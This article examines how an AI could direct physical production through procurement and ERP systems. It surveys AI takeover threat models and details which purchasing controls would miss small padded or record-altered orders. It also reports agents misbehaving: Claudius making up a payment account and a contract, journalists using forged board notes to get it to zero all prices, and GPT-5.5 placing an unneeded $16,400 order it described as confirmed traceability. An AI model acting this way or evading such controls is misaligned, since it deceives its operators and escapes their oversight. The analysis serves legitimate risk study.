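# Directing physical production through procurement, ordering and enterprise systems

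## The claim, and how an order becomes a delivered product

Procurement means obtaining goods and services from other businesses. For example, a pump maker may buy metal castings and a laboratory may buy reagents instead of making them. Much of this now happens through software. An employee enters a request, a supplier replies by email or through a web portal, and a bank transfers the money. The buyer and the maker may never meet. Many products come from contract manufacturers, which make goods to another company's design.

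The claim in writing on AI risk is that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could get physical goods made by ordering them. This answers an old objection that an AI runs on computers and has no hands, so it seems to have no way of making anything. The AI would act as an AI agent, an AI model that takes actions through software over many steps, such as sending email or placing orders. The people who made and shipped the goods would not know what they were for.

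### Where the claim comes from

The idea long predates any AI that could have tried it. In *Re: Proteins and processors*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) asked a mailing list to imagine what a visitor from eight million years in the future, with a backpack full of DVDs, could build with 1999 technology, and how fast. He thought an AI on the internet would be in the same position, and that it might send out a DNA sequence to be made into protein and receive a molecular machine able to build better ones. He added that he was no specialist and did not know how plausible this was. The message he was answering had already raised a practical difficulty: laboratories can make short protein chains chemically, but they need a living system to produce a protein of some 500 amino acids, and nearly always have to purify it heavily afterwards.

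In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky answers the objection that a fast mind can work only as fast as the people who carry out its orders. He imagines an AI that has learned to design DNA whose protein products fold into useful parts. The AI emails the sequences to online laboratories that synthesise DNA and ship it by courier, some of which then advertised a 72-hour turnaround. It finds at least one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool, and this person receives the vials and mixes them. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds a better one, and so on. Yudkowsky estimated that the whole process would take about a week.

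He also warned his readers that every detail added to a story of this kind makes it less probable, even though people tend to find it more convincing. But he did not think the details mattered much. He compared the AI's task to that of a hacker who combines small weaknesses in a computer system to gain full control. "If one path is blocked, you choose another," he wrote.

Yudkowsky returned to the scenario in "AGI Ruin" (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. In the 2008 version, the AI might fool its human helper with a background story. In the 2022 version, it bribes or persuades a person "who has no idea they're dealing with an AGI" (artificial general intelligence). These are different kinds of ignorance, because a supplier can know who the customer is but misjudge what the goods are for, or understand the goods but be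 wrong about the customer. Export officials distinguish between end use, the purpose the goods finally serve, and end user, whoever uses them for that purpose.

Critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. Yudkowsky notes that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. But predicting the shape of a given protein is a different task from designing one that does a new job, and the self-building machinery at the end of his chain remains conjecture.

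A claim about ordering does not have to depend on nanotechnology, and other writers have tried to make it without that assumption. In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, Katja Grace (2014) asked readers on MIRI's behalf what an AI might do without a solution to protein folding or a DNA laboratory to contact. She wanted ways for an AI on an internet-connected computer to gain substantial physical resources or manufacturing ability, preferably using technology that ordinary scientists expected within 15 years.

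The most mundane reply was that the AI could run a successful company and buy things. One reader argued that an AI in charge of a firm like Google could buy up robot manufacturers without giving any specific reason, and outsiders would invent cover stories for it. Another reader doubted that a chief executive has that much freedom, because one can negotiate a merger but cannot hire a team of scientists and tell them to start mass-producing nerve gas. Authority to spend rarely covers every kind of purchase, and the two readers disagree about how far it extends before somebody asks a question.

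Another complaint was that without stated assumptions about the technology and the AI's abilities, the exercise would produce only scary stories. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* starts from much the same complaint and proposes picking one specific technology, fixing the assumptions about the AI, including what physical equipment it can operate, and estimating the time or resources it would need.

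In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky drops the assumptions of superintelligence and nanotechnology. He assumes AIs that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do, and he estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. To be safe from shutdown, the AIs would need property. They could use threats, lies or honest promises to win over human allies, who could rent servers and buy land in their own names. The AIs could also send money to outside bank accounts, and people could, knowingly or not, manufacture robots with hidden means of control. Karnofsky calls all this speculative, and it is. Servers, land and factory equipment are ordinary goods already on sale, so the AIs would not have to invent anything before they started buying. But they would have to place an enormous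 number of orders. Fooling one person with a beaker would no longer be enough, because a great many suppliers, landlords and banks would have to remain unaware of the plan, probably for months or years.

The nanotechnology version still has defenders. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that a superintelligence could work out nanotechnology, but they say the book's takeover scenario deliberately leaves it out. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) thinks that by the time any AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems would either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. If he is right, the more boring ways, such as buying things through the ordinary economy, deserve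 closer study than nanotechnology.

Ordering works only while there are people to take the orders. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to sustain itself without any human labour within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. Part of Lee's case is that chipmaking depends on tacit knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Cotra replies that developers will train AI systems on such knowledge because doing so is profitable. Lacking this knowledge hardly matters to an AI that only wants to buy chips, since the foundry (a contract manufacturer of computer chips) supplies the know-how along with the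 goods, but an AI that wanted to get rid of the foundry's staff would have to acquire it.

### Six conditions

For an order to do what the claim requires, six things have to go right.

1. The AI places the order. It needs access to a purchasing system, a supplier's website or at least an email account, and it has to know what to ask for.
2. A supplier accepts the buyer. Many suppliers carry out customer screening, commonly called "know your customer": they check who a buyer is and whether the order fits that buyer.
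3. The supplier makes the goods, and makes them correctly from the information it has.
4. The payment clears.
5. No reviewer stops the order, whether at the buyer, the supplier, the bank or the border. Reviewers look for red flags, features of an order that oblige or prompt the seller to ask questions before supplying.
6. Someone receives the goods and puts them to the use the AI had in mind.

All six have to hold, so the chance that one order succeeds is a product:

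P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

where each p is the probability of one condition given that the earlier ones held. At 90% each, the order succeeds 53% of the time. At 50% each, it succeeds less than 2% of the time. This is Yudkowsky's warning about detailed stories, in numbers. His remark about choosing another path has its own arithmetic: over n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, so even with 50% for each condition, a hundred attempts would give the AI about a 79% chance.

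These percentages are only illustrations, and they depend heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. A supplier that refuses an order for a good reason will probably refuse the same order tomorrow, and a run of refusals can attract attention. Retries also help less when the product is complicated. A machine with 60 bought-in parts needs 60 successful orders, so one success in 60 attempts gets the AI only one of those parts.

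The need for a recipient used to look like the most awkward condition, since Yudkowsky's AI has to find somebody, but there is now a website for hiring people. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes Rentahuman.ai, where people list their skills and location and AI agents hire them for physical tasks, paying in stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value. The founder reported 10,000 users within 48 hours. The Decoder thought the site was probably a joke, and heise online, in *Rent a human*, asked whether it was a logical division of labour or nonsense. Sign-ups are weak evidence in any case, because they do not show how many people did a job for an AI agent and got paid.

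### Two hundred pump housings

An everyday order shows who can notice what. Suppose a company that makes water pumps has to deliver 240. It runs its purchasing, stock, production and accounts through an ERP (enterprise resource planning) system, which serves as its shared record. The system includes a bill of materials, which lists the parts and quantities needed to make one pump, including one cast metal housing. The warehouse holds 40 housings, so the company is 200 short.

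The ERP system, or a production planner working in it, raises a requisition, which is an internal request to buy. The planner can see which pumps need the housings, for which customers and by what date, but nobody outside the company sees the requisition or these details.

A buyer in the purchasing department then chooses a supplier and turns the requisition into a purchase order, the document that commits the company to buy stated goods at a stated price. This order is for 200 housings made to a particular drawing at $85 each, $17,000 in all, with a delivery date and address. Because the total is above the buyer's $10,000 approval limit, the purchasing manager must approve it too. The manager sees the supplier, the total and the budget it comes out of, and may well approve the order without opening the drawing.

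At the supplier, a sales clerk checks the price, the workshop's capacity and the customer's credit, then sends back a confirmation with a delivery date. The clerk might ask an unknown customer more questions or require payment up front. The clerk sees the buyer's name and the drawing but not the requisition behind them. In the workshop, machinists see the drawing, the material, the tolerances and a job number, and an inspector measures the finished parts. They can tell they are making a pump housing, but the drawing usually doesn't show whether the pump will move water, fuel or a more hazardous substance.

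A dispatch clerk packs the housings and hands them to a carrier, who sees two addresses, a weight and a short description. If the shipment crosses a border, customs officers also see a declared value. When it arrives, a warehouse clerk at the pump company counts the housings, finds four cracked, and records a goods receipt for 196.

Meanwhile the supplier has sent an invoice for all 200. Before paying, the accounts department compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, a check called a three-way match. The figures don't match, so the department holds the invoice until the supplier takes off $340 for the cracked housings. It then pays $16,660. The bank sees who is paying whom, the amount and a reference number.

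Nobody outside the pump company knows what the housings are for, and neither the clerk who counts them nor the clerk who pays for them needs to know. This division of knowledge is the strongest support for the claim. However, about a dozen people handle the order or its paperwork, and a routine comparison caught a $340 discrepancy when nobody suspected anything. The comparison only tests whether the records agree. If all 200 housings had arrived intact, the invoice would have gone through whatever the company planned to do with them.

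The chain can be shorter than this. On-demand manufacturers are contract manufacturers that quote and accept small orders online from an uploaded design file. They may use a web page to do the job that a sales clerk does at the pump company's supplier. Cloud laboratories, which are automated and let customers specify experiments remotely through software, offer something similar for biology and chemistry.

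### How an AI could come to be the buyer

The simplest way is for a company to give an AI agent the job, along with a list of approved suppliers, a budget and its own approval limit. The agent's orders are genuine, so the supplier has no reason to refuse them. The obstacles are inside the company. A manager has to approve large orders, a planner may ask why an order for 200 housings has become 260, and warehouse staff may notice the extra 60 when they arrive. Grace's readers were arguing about this situation, and Yudkowsky's 2022 essay includes an extreme case, in which an AI is explicitly authorised to build the dangerous thing.

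An AI could also steal access, such as by taking over a buyer's login. It would then be using the company's reputation and credit without permission. But confirmations and invoices would still go to the company's staff, and so would the goods unless the AI got the delivery address changed, which a careful supplier may query. Karnofsky describes AIs that appear to be working hard for their company while using its servers for their own ends, which falls somewhere between stolen access and delegated authority.

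Alternatively, the AI could buy through its own account, hidden behind a human ally or a front company (one that buys in its own name for a hidden end user). No manager or planner would supervise it, but it would start with no trading history, credit or loading dock, and it would have to find a bank that will take it as a customer. This kind of buyer isn't subject to an employer's approval limits, and a supplier's identity check won't stop an AI agent whose employer really is the customer.

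## Enterprise systems that generate and approve orders

When the pump company's ERP system raises a requisition, it uses stored records to calculate what to buy, so no employee has to decide that supplies are running low. Anyone who can change those records, whether a planner, a clerk or an AI agent with a login, can therefore change what the company buys without writing a purchase order.

### From records to quantities

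Each part has an item record, which holds its drawing number, usual supplier, lead time (how long it takes to arrive after the company orders it) and safety stock (how much the company wants to keep in reserve). Each supplier has a record with its address, agreed prices, payment terms and bank account. The bill of materials links parts to products, and the stock records show what is in the warehouse and what is on order.

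Material requirements planning (MRP) is the calculation that turns all this into proposed orders. Rolls-Royce and General Electric computerized it in the early 1950s, so it does not require AI.

Suppose the company now has to start assembling 500 pumps in week 20. Each pump takes one housing, so it needs 500 housings, and it wants to have 50 left over as safety stock. It has 120 in the warehouse and another 80 on order that will arrive in time. The number to buy is:

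500 + 50 − 120 − 80 = 350

ERP manuals describe the same arithmetic in different terms. In SYSPRO's *Requirements Calculation*, safety stock counts as demand, and the system carries any surplus or shortage forward to the next date on which something moves. In SAP's *Net Requirements Calculation*, when stock and expected deliveries don't cover a requirement, the system calculates the shortage and creates a "procurement proposal". The proposed quantity can differ from the shortage because companies can set a minimum or maximum lot size for each part, as SAP's *Calculating Procurement Quantity* explains. If the casting supplier won't take orders for fewer than 400 housings, the system proposes 400 instead of 350.

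Next comes the date. The casting supplier has a lead time of six weeks, so the order has to go out in week 14. The system works through every other part on the bill of materials in the same way:

| Part | Per pump | Needed for 500 pumps | Safety stock | In stock | On order | To order | Lead time | Order in week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 1 | 500 | 50 | 120 | 80 | 350 | 6 weeks | 14 |
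| Impeller | 1 | 500 | 50 | 300 | 0 | 250 | 4 weeks | 16 |
| Seal | 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 700 | 0 | 400 | 2 weeks | 18 |
| Bolt | 8 | 4,000 | 500 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

If the company makes its own impellers (the rotating part that moves the water), the 250 impellers become a production order, and the impeller has its own bill of materials. Each impeller takes 2 kg of bronze, so the workshop needs 500 kg by week 16. With no bronze in stock and a three-week lead time, the company has to order it in week 13. The first purchase order is therefore for bronze, with no reference to pumps, and goes out seven weeks before pump assembly starts.

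Within the company, planners can still trace materials to the customer orders that require them. SYSPRO creates a "pegging record" for every quantity of demand or supply that enters the calculation. A planner can follow these records from the bronze to the impellers, the pumps, and the customers who ordered the pumps.

### Reorder points

For cheap parts that a company uses steadily, planners often skip the breakdown and set a reorder point, a stock level at which the system proposes buying more. SAP's *Understanding the Net Requirements Calculation for Reorder Point Planning* gives the formula:

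reorder point = safety stock + expected daily demand × replenishment lead time

If the workshop uses 40 seals a day, a delivery takes nine days and the safety stock is 100, the reorder point is 100 + 40 × 9 = 460. When the stock falls to 460, the system proposes an order, and if usage and delivery time are as expected, 100 seals remain when the delivery arrives.

A more detailed version also calculates the safety stock. Syed, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Framework for Smart Inventory Replenishment*, write it as:

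ROP = μL + zσ√L

Here μ is average daily demand, L is the lead time in days, σ is the standard deviation of daily demand (how much it typically varies), and z is a number the company chooses based on how much it wants to avoid running out. If demand follows a normal distribution, a z of 1.65 means the stock lasts until the delivery about 95% of the time. The formula uses √L because busy and quiet days partly cancel out, so the uncertainty over nine days is only three times that of one day. If σ is 20 seals, the safety stock is 1.65 × 20 × 3 = 99, or roughly the 100 given above.

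A planner can type in the reorder point or let a forecasting program calculate and update it. Either way, the resulting order comes with less of a record of why it was created than an MRP order does. According to SAP's *Net Requirements Calculation for Reorder Point Planning*, the system displays customer requirements but leaves them out of the calculation. A planner can check that stock was low, but the calculation doesn't tie the order to any particular pump or customer.

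### From proposal to purchase order

Up to this point the orders are only proposals. Microsoft's *Firm planned orders*, part of the manual for its Dynamics 365 supply-chain software, describes three ways to turn them into real orders. A planner can pick them from a list. The system can release them automatically during a planning run if their order date falls within a set number of days. Or a scheduled job can release every proposal that matches criteria someone set earlier, such as orders for one supplier.

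A planning run can automatically release purchase orders only for items that already have a supplier on record. Microsoft warns that careless use of the scheduled job can create "massive numbers of unwanted" orders, and tells users to preview the list first. The system keeps a history of what it released. Logan Consulting, which advises companies on this software, normally recommends leaving automatic release off at first and turning it on once the proposals are predictable and repeatable, starting with a day or two's worth of orders.

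Other controls determine whether a person must approve an order. IBM's *Purchase order automation* advises companies to settle who may request goods, who approves them and at what thresholds, and which suppliers to use. The software can then enforce these rules without manual follow-up. Amazon Business, Amazon's service for companies, describes software that routes each order to an approver according to its amount, its category or the cost centre that pays for it. At the pump company, the order for 350 housings costs $29,750 and goes to the purchasing manager for approval, but the order for 400 seals, at perhaps $6 each, falls within the buyer's own limit.

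The budget check compares an order with what the department has left to spend, ideally after subtracting orders it has placed but not yet paid for. Depending on its settings, the system either blocks an order that exceeds the budget or only shows a warning.

Supplier onboarding usually happens only once, before the first order. Someone collects the supplier's registration details, tax number and bank details, perhaps also collecting quality certificates or visiting the factory, and creates the supplier record. Later orders rely on that record.

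Companies also try to divide purchasing tasks among different employees, so that a dishonest employee would need an accomplice to commit fraud. This is called separation of duties. The employee who creates a supplier record shouldn't approve orders to that supplier, and neither that employee nor the approver should confirm that the goods arrived or release the payment. ERP systems enforce this by giving each login only certain permissions.

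The separation of roles depends on the people in them being independent of one another, and AI agents could weaken that independence. An agent that holds the logins for several roles removes the separation. If separate agents fill the roles but are all copies of one model, the roles are formally separate, but a flaw that leads one copy to raise a bad order may lead another to approve it. Keeping a person in at least one of the roles would preserve some of the protection, if that person checks more than the order's total.

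Finally, the order goes to the supplier. Syed and colleagues list the usual channels: email, a direct connection to the supplier's software, or electronic data interchange (EDI), in which the two companies' computers exchange documents in an agreed format. With EDI, the supplier's own ERP system may book the order automatically, so a sales clerk who might have asked about it may never see it.

### How many orders leave without a person looking

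Large retailers have published the most about these systems. Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems* describes how a small team set out in 2011 to automate the company's buying. In trials lasting several months, algorithms managed some products while staff managed others in the traditional way. Staff could override the algorithms but did so only a small percentage of the time. Around 2014, Amazon made several product categories "100% automated", and over the next few years it extended the system across its retail business.

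*How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an extract in TheWrap from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*, describes the change from the buyers' side. By 2015 the programme was called Hands off the Wheel, and senior managers were setting targets for the share of actions that should involve no employee. They discouraged manual changes, some of which needed the consent of the manager in charge of a whole category. This reversed the usual approval limit, since employees sometimes needed permission to change an order that the algorithm could place without any.

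The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that algorithms had taken over forecasting, ordering and price negotiation from Amazon's retail teams. Inside Retail (2025) reported that the same division's systems still make buying decisions worldwide. Both reports concern the goods that Amazon buys to resell. Amazon says about 60% of its store's sales come from independent sellers, who decide for themselves what to stock.

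Alibaba made a similar change. Its algorithms used to make recommendations that buyers could ignore. *AI vs. human buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer system in which the algorithm's decision is final, and reports that it led to fewer stockouts and less excess stock than human buyers did. By October 2025, one algorithm was managing replenishment for every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its online shopping site, according to *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026). It covered over 100,000 products in about 20 warehouses, or more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

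The algorithm's basic formula would be familiar to a pump planner. The order equals a target level minus everything in stock or on its way, and is never less than zero. With a target of 550 and 200 housings in hand or on order, it gives 350 again. Here, though, a neural network sets the target, using 190 inputs such as past sales, forecasts and upcoming promotions. In April 2025 Alibaba extended the algorithm to all of its imported products and 87% of its domestic ones. Alibaba simulated what the old methods would have done that month and estimated that the change cut the time goods sat in stock by one day for imports and two for domestic products, with no noticeable effect on how often they ran out.

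The Alibaba figure counts the products that the algorithm covers. JD.com, another Chinese retailer, has published a figure closer to the share of orders left unchanged. *Supercharged by Advanced Analytics, JD.com Attains Agility, Resilience, and Shared Value* (Hu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) defines the auto-replenishment rate as the share of order value that the model generated and sales managers accepted unchanged. In a pilot covering tea utensils and condiments, this rate rose from 14.03% in May 2020 to about 71% two months later. It includes proposals that managers studied before accepting, so it is an upper limit on the share of order value that nobody considered.

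Figures for companies in general are weaker. Zycus, which sells purchasing software, estimates that 30–60% of orders on ordinary platforms are "touchless" and says that only AI agents can exceed this. The estimate deserves some suspicion because Zycus sells such agents. The benchmarking organisation APQC has two measures that are easy to confuse, *Percentage of annual number of purchase orders that are automated* and *Percentage of Purchase Orders Approved Electronically* (2026). An order that a manager reads carefully and approves on a screen would count towards the second measure, but it would not be touchless.

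Controls on purchase orders don't cover spending that is made without one. Customers of Procurify, another software company, put 76.9% of their spending through purchase orders in 2025, up from 71.8% in 2023, according to Procurify's *2026 Procurement Benchmarks*. Card limits or invoice checks may have covered part of the remaining 23%.

It is realistic to assume that a large company can send out an order nobody has looked at, and the biggest retailers have done this routinely for years. However, most of the good evidence is about shops restocking things they already sell. A factory ordering parts made to a drawing may well automate less, and the published figures don't show how much less.

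### How a changed record spreads

MRP treats its records as correct. Suppose somebody changes the pump's bill of materials so that each pump takes two housings instead of one. The next planning run calculates that the same 500 pumps require 1,000 housings and proposes buying 850 instead of 350. The excess comes from a correct calculation on a wrong number, without anyone placing a suspicious order, and it will recur with every batch until someone corrects the record.

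Bad product data can spoil demand forecasts. According to another extract from Kantrowitz's book in TheWrap, Ralf Herbrich, who led Amazon's machine learning team, could not understand why the forecasts for white socks were so poor. He ordered a review of the inputs, which found that Amazon had 58,000 colour categories, many of them misspellings. Forecasts recovered once the company standardised the categories. Herbrich noticed the problem because white socks should be easy to predict, whereas a wrong forecast for an obscure product with erratic sales might not have puzzled anyone.

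Changes can have larger consequences in centralised systems. At Alibaba, staff set business objectives in the operational system, such as how much weight to give to avoiding stockouts. These automatically become part of what the algorithm is trained to optimise, and the company tries to retrain it about every six weeks. A changed objective could therefore shift orders across a million combinations of product and warehouse without altering any individual product's record.

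Several routines could expose the extra 500 housings, at different times:

- **Planners** have the earliest chance. They can see that the proposal has more than doubled and follow the pegging records back to the bill of materials. SAP's older manual also describes messages that alert the planner to exceptions, such as stock falling below the safety level. None of this helps if the system releases orders automatically and the planner reads only the exceptions.
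- **The supplier** may query an order for 850 from a customer who normally takes 300 or so, if only to ask whether it can deliver in two batches. It may also be delighted.
- **Budget reports** compare planned with actual spending. The extra housings cost $42,500. If the report includes orders not yet paid for, this shows up at the end of the month, probably before the castings arrive. Otherwise it appears after the invoice.
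- **Assembly workers** will find that the pump has room for only one housing.
- **Stock counts** compare the shelves with the records. They would reveal housings that had gone missing, but if all 850 arrived and a clerk recorded them correctly, the count would match. The surplus would show up only later, as stock that nobody uses.

The three-way match would not help, since all the records would agree on 850.

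Changing the part instead of the quantity leaves different signs. If the item record pointed to another drawing, the quantity and supplier would look normal, and the total cost might not change. But a casting supplier needs a new mould for a new shape, and would almost certainly get in touch about the cost. If the supplier record were changed, orders would go to a different company, and the old supplier would eventually ask why its orders had stopped.

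All these routines are best at catching changes that are large or that interfere with somebody's job. An increase from 350 housings to 365 would probably pass as a planner's caution. An AI could get 15 spare housings this way, but it would have to repeat this many times to accumulate much, and the surplus would still be in the company's own warehouse.

### Repeat orders and new ones

The orders described so far are for parts the company already buys from suppliers it already knows. A new part has no item record, no agreed price and no history to forecast from. Somebody has to supply a drawing or specification and get a quotation. A new supplier has to go through onboarding, and someone has to find the money for unbudgeted spending, which in most companies means explaining what it is for. Each of these steps involves a person who would not have seen a repeat order.

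*From Automation to Autonomy* (Romano, 2026), an analysis for the research firm IBISWorld, describes a similar division of work. Software can check routine requests against policy and forward low-risk ones, while purchasing staff choose suppliers, weigh commercial trade-offs and handle expensive exceptions. At one car-parts company Romano describes, AI helped find suppliers and compare bids, but sourcing still took six to eight weeks, down from 12 to 14, and managers still handled the final negotiations.

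Romano also argues that irregular one-off purchases especially need human judgement, because the records are messy and there is no pattern to learn from. The advice is sensible, but such purchases may not get much attention, because they belong to what buyers call tail spend, the spending outside the categories and suppliers that a company manages closely. A small purchase of something unfamiliar may therefore get less scrutiny than a large routine one.

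The division of work between algorithms and people also changes over time. A few years ago Linwei Xin, one of the researchers behind the Alibaba study, told Chicago Booth that algorithms alone could not manage products with frequent promotions and price changes, and that suppliers might find it "weird" to deal with a customer that had no person on the other side. Alibaba's current algorithm takes promotions as an input and covers every product that the company itself sells on Tmall. Amazon Science's *reMARS revisited* describes an Amazon system that decides which products to buy as well as how many, though presumably it chooses from what suppliers already offer.

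A misaligned AI inside a company could most easily obtain more of what the company already buys. A pump maker buys castings, seals and bronze, which are of little use for a takeover. But a company that runs data centres buys servers by the thousand, and an order a few per cent above plan would look like ordinary growth.

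## AI agents that buy goods

Alibaba's replenishment algorithm determines how many units of a known product to order. An AI agent built on a language model can also look for suppliers, write to them, compare their offers and negotiate prices. Companies have mostly left this work to staff. Since 2025, a few companies have let such agents spend real money, usually in small shops.

### The office shop

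In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company's model Claude ran a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, built the system with Anthropic and restocked the fridge.

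In the first phase, which lasted about a month, Claudius never dealt with an outside supplier. Its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling it. So this phase tested whether an agent can choose what to order, but not whether a supplier will accept it as a customer.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. It also reordered products that were running low and refused orders for sensitive items. But it managed money badly. After tungsten cubes became popular with staff, it made a large purchase of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which Anthropic says caused the shop's steepest loss. It also did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and for a while it told customers to pay into an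 account that it had made up.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, opened shops in New York and London, and gave Claudius a web browser and a stock system that always showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting. Claudius still had no way to pay, so a person checked every purchase. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and helped the agents out of awkward situations with customers.

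Anthropic also installed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to approve financial decisions. Cash refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic observes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. Copies of one model would weaken a company's separation of duties in the same way. For example, when an employee proposed fixing a price in advance for onions to be bought in January, both agents were ready to contract for 400 lb. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

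Anthropic then lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel and twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero. The second time, they used forged notes of a board meeting to convince Claudius that the supervising agent's authority had been suspended, so having an approver didn't help much. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, all of which arrived, and it finished more than $1,000 in the red.

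In a later Anthropic experiment, Project Deal, agents negotiated with each other in an internal marketplace, buying and selling on people's behalf. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) treats it as a continuation of the office shop.

### A store and a café

Andon Labs has since moved on to businesses that buy from ordinary suppliers. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company was using a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement and employing people for the physical work.

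An AI-run store opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Its founders signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, a corporate credit card and $100,000. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna handling stock, prices, hiring and suppliers while attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Luna's early mistakes included buying too many toilet seat covers, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 remained.

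Accounts differ on how much Luna decides alone. In its post for Andon Market, *On Running a Real Business*, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, such as ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards, mostly without human input. It says it consults its human board when tools break or it has doubts about strategy. But an SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), wrote that people still have to rubber-stamp every decision. A clerk there told IEEE Spectrum that he almost felt he was in charge, with an AI keeping a checklist. An agent's description of its own work is weak evidence by itself. During the first phase of Project Vend, for example, Claudius claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address.

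The Stockholm café gives better evidence about suppliers. Andon Labs gave Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, the café's lease and a budget of $21,000. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona listed the tasks, including the food business registration and the landlord's approvals, then advertised for baristas and hired two. It also opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). So an AI agent can get ordinary suppliers to accept it, at least when it orders ordinary food for a café with a street address, since a bakery has little reason to care who placed such an order.

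Mona chose quantities badly. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. It also sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change orders it had got wrong. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

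Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that Mona's earlier orders had dropped out of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. If so, this is a problem that material requirements planning solved decades ago by subtracting stock and open orders from the quantity needed. An agent that had to check an ERP system before buying would probably make fewer such mistakes.

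PBS reported that the café had sales of more than $5,700 in its first weeks and less than $5,000 of its budget left. Some of the spending was for setup. But Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, found in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café earned in revenue.

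Neither business is a clean test of an agent's ability to buy goods, since a shop can fail because of its prices, its location or its novelty wearing off. For the argument about takeover, profit matters less than whether the goods arrive. The agents found sellers and placed orders, and the goods, including a large number of napkins, generally arrived. These were all consumer goods, delivered to premises that people had rented and staffed.

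### Buying inside an ERP system

Simulations can check purchasing decisions more precisely. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) introduces ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in the ERP system Odoo. Ten people with at least five years' experience of ERP systems helped design the tasks. For each task, optimisation software works out the best plan in advance. Another program then checks the records the agent leaves against the task's rules and that plan.

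One of the easier tasks shows what this involves. Four customers want a total of 32 sound-absorbing panels within six to eight days, and the warehouse has 27, so the company is five short. It sells the panels at $442.85 and requires a margin of at least 28.7% on any units it has to buy. Four suppliers offer them:

| Delivery | Minimum order | Price per panel | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 | $380.63 | Margin is only 14% |
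| 6 days | 11 | $278.72 | None |
| 12 days | 9 | $253.30 | Too late |
| 18 days | 18 | $143.53 | Too late |

The reference solution is to buy 11 panels for $3,065.92 to cover a shortage of five, and keep the other six. A manager who saw that order might well think it was a mistake.

Across all the complete sets of results, agents followed every rule in 25.9% of attempts and found the best plan in 17.4%. GPT-5.5, working through Odoo's programming interface, followed every rule in 59.2% of attempts and found the best plan in 36.5%, at about $5 per task. Through the web pages a human clerk would use, it followed every rule in only 12.7% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 40.1%. Most failures came from breaking an explicit rule, very often one about timing. Agents that kept to the rules usually came close to the best plan. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so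 current agents would probably score higher.

In one failed attempt, GPT-5.5 had to screen draft customer orders and supply only those that met company policy. It found that one order qualified and that stock seemed to cover it. It considered a purchase order for zero units, then planned one for 19 units at $865.41 each, a total of about $16,400. It wrote in its reasoning log, "This is not strictly necessary, but being explicit is important." At the end it reported that it had confirmed a "traceability" purchase order linked to the customer's order.

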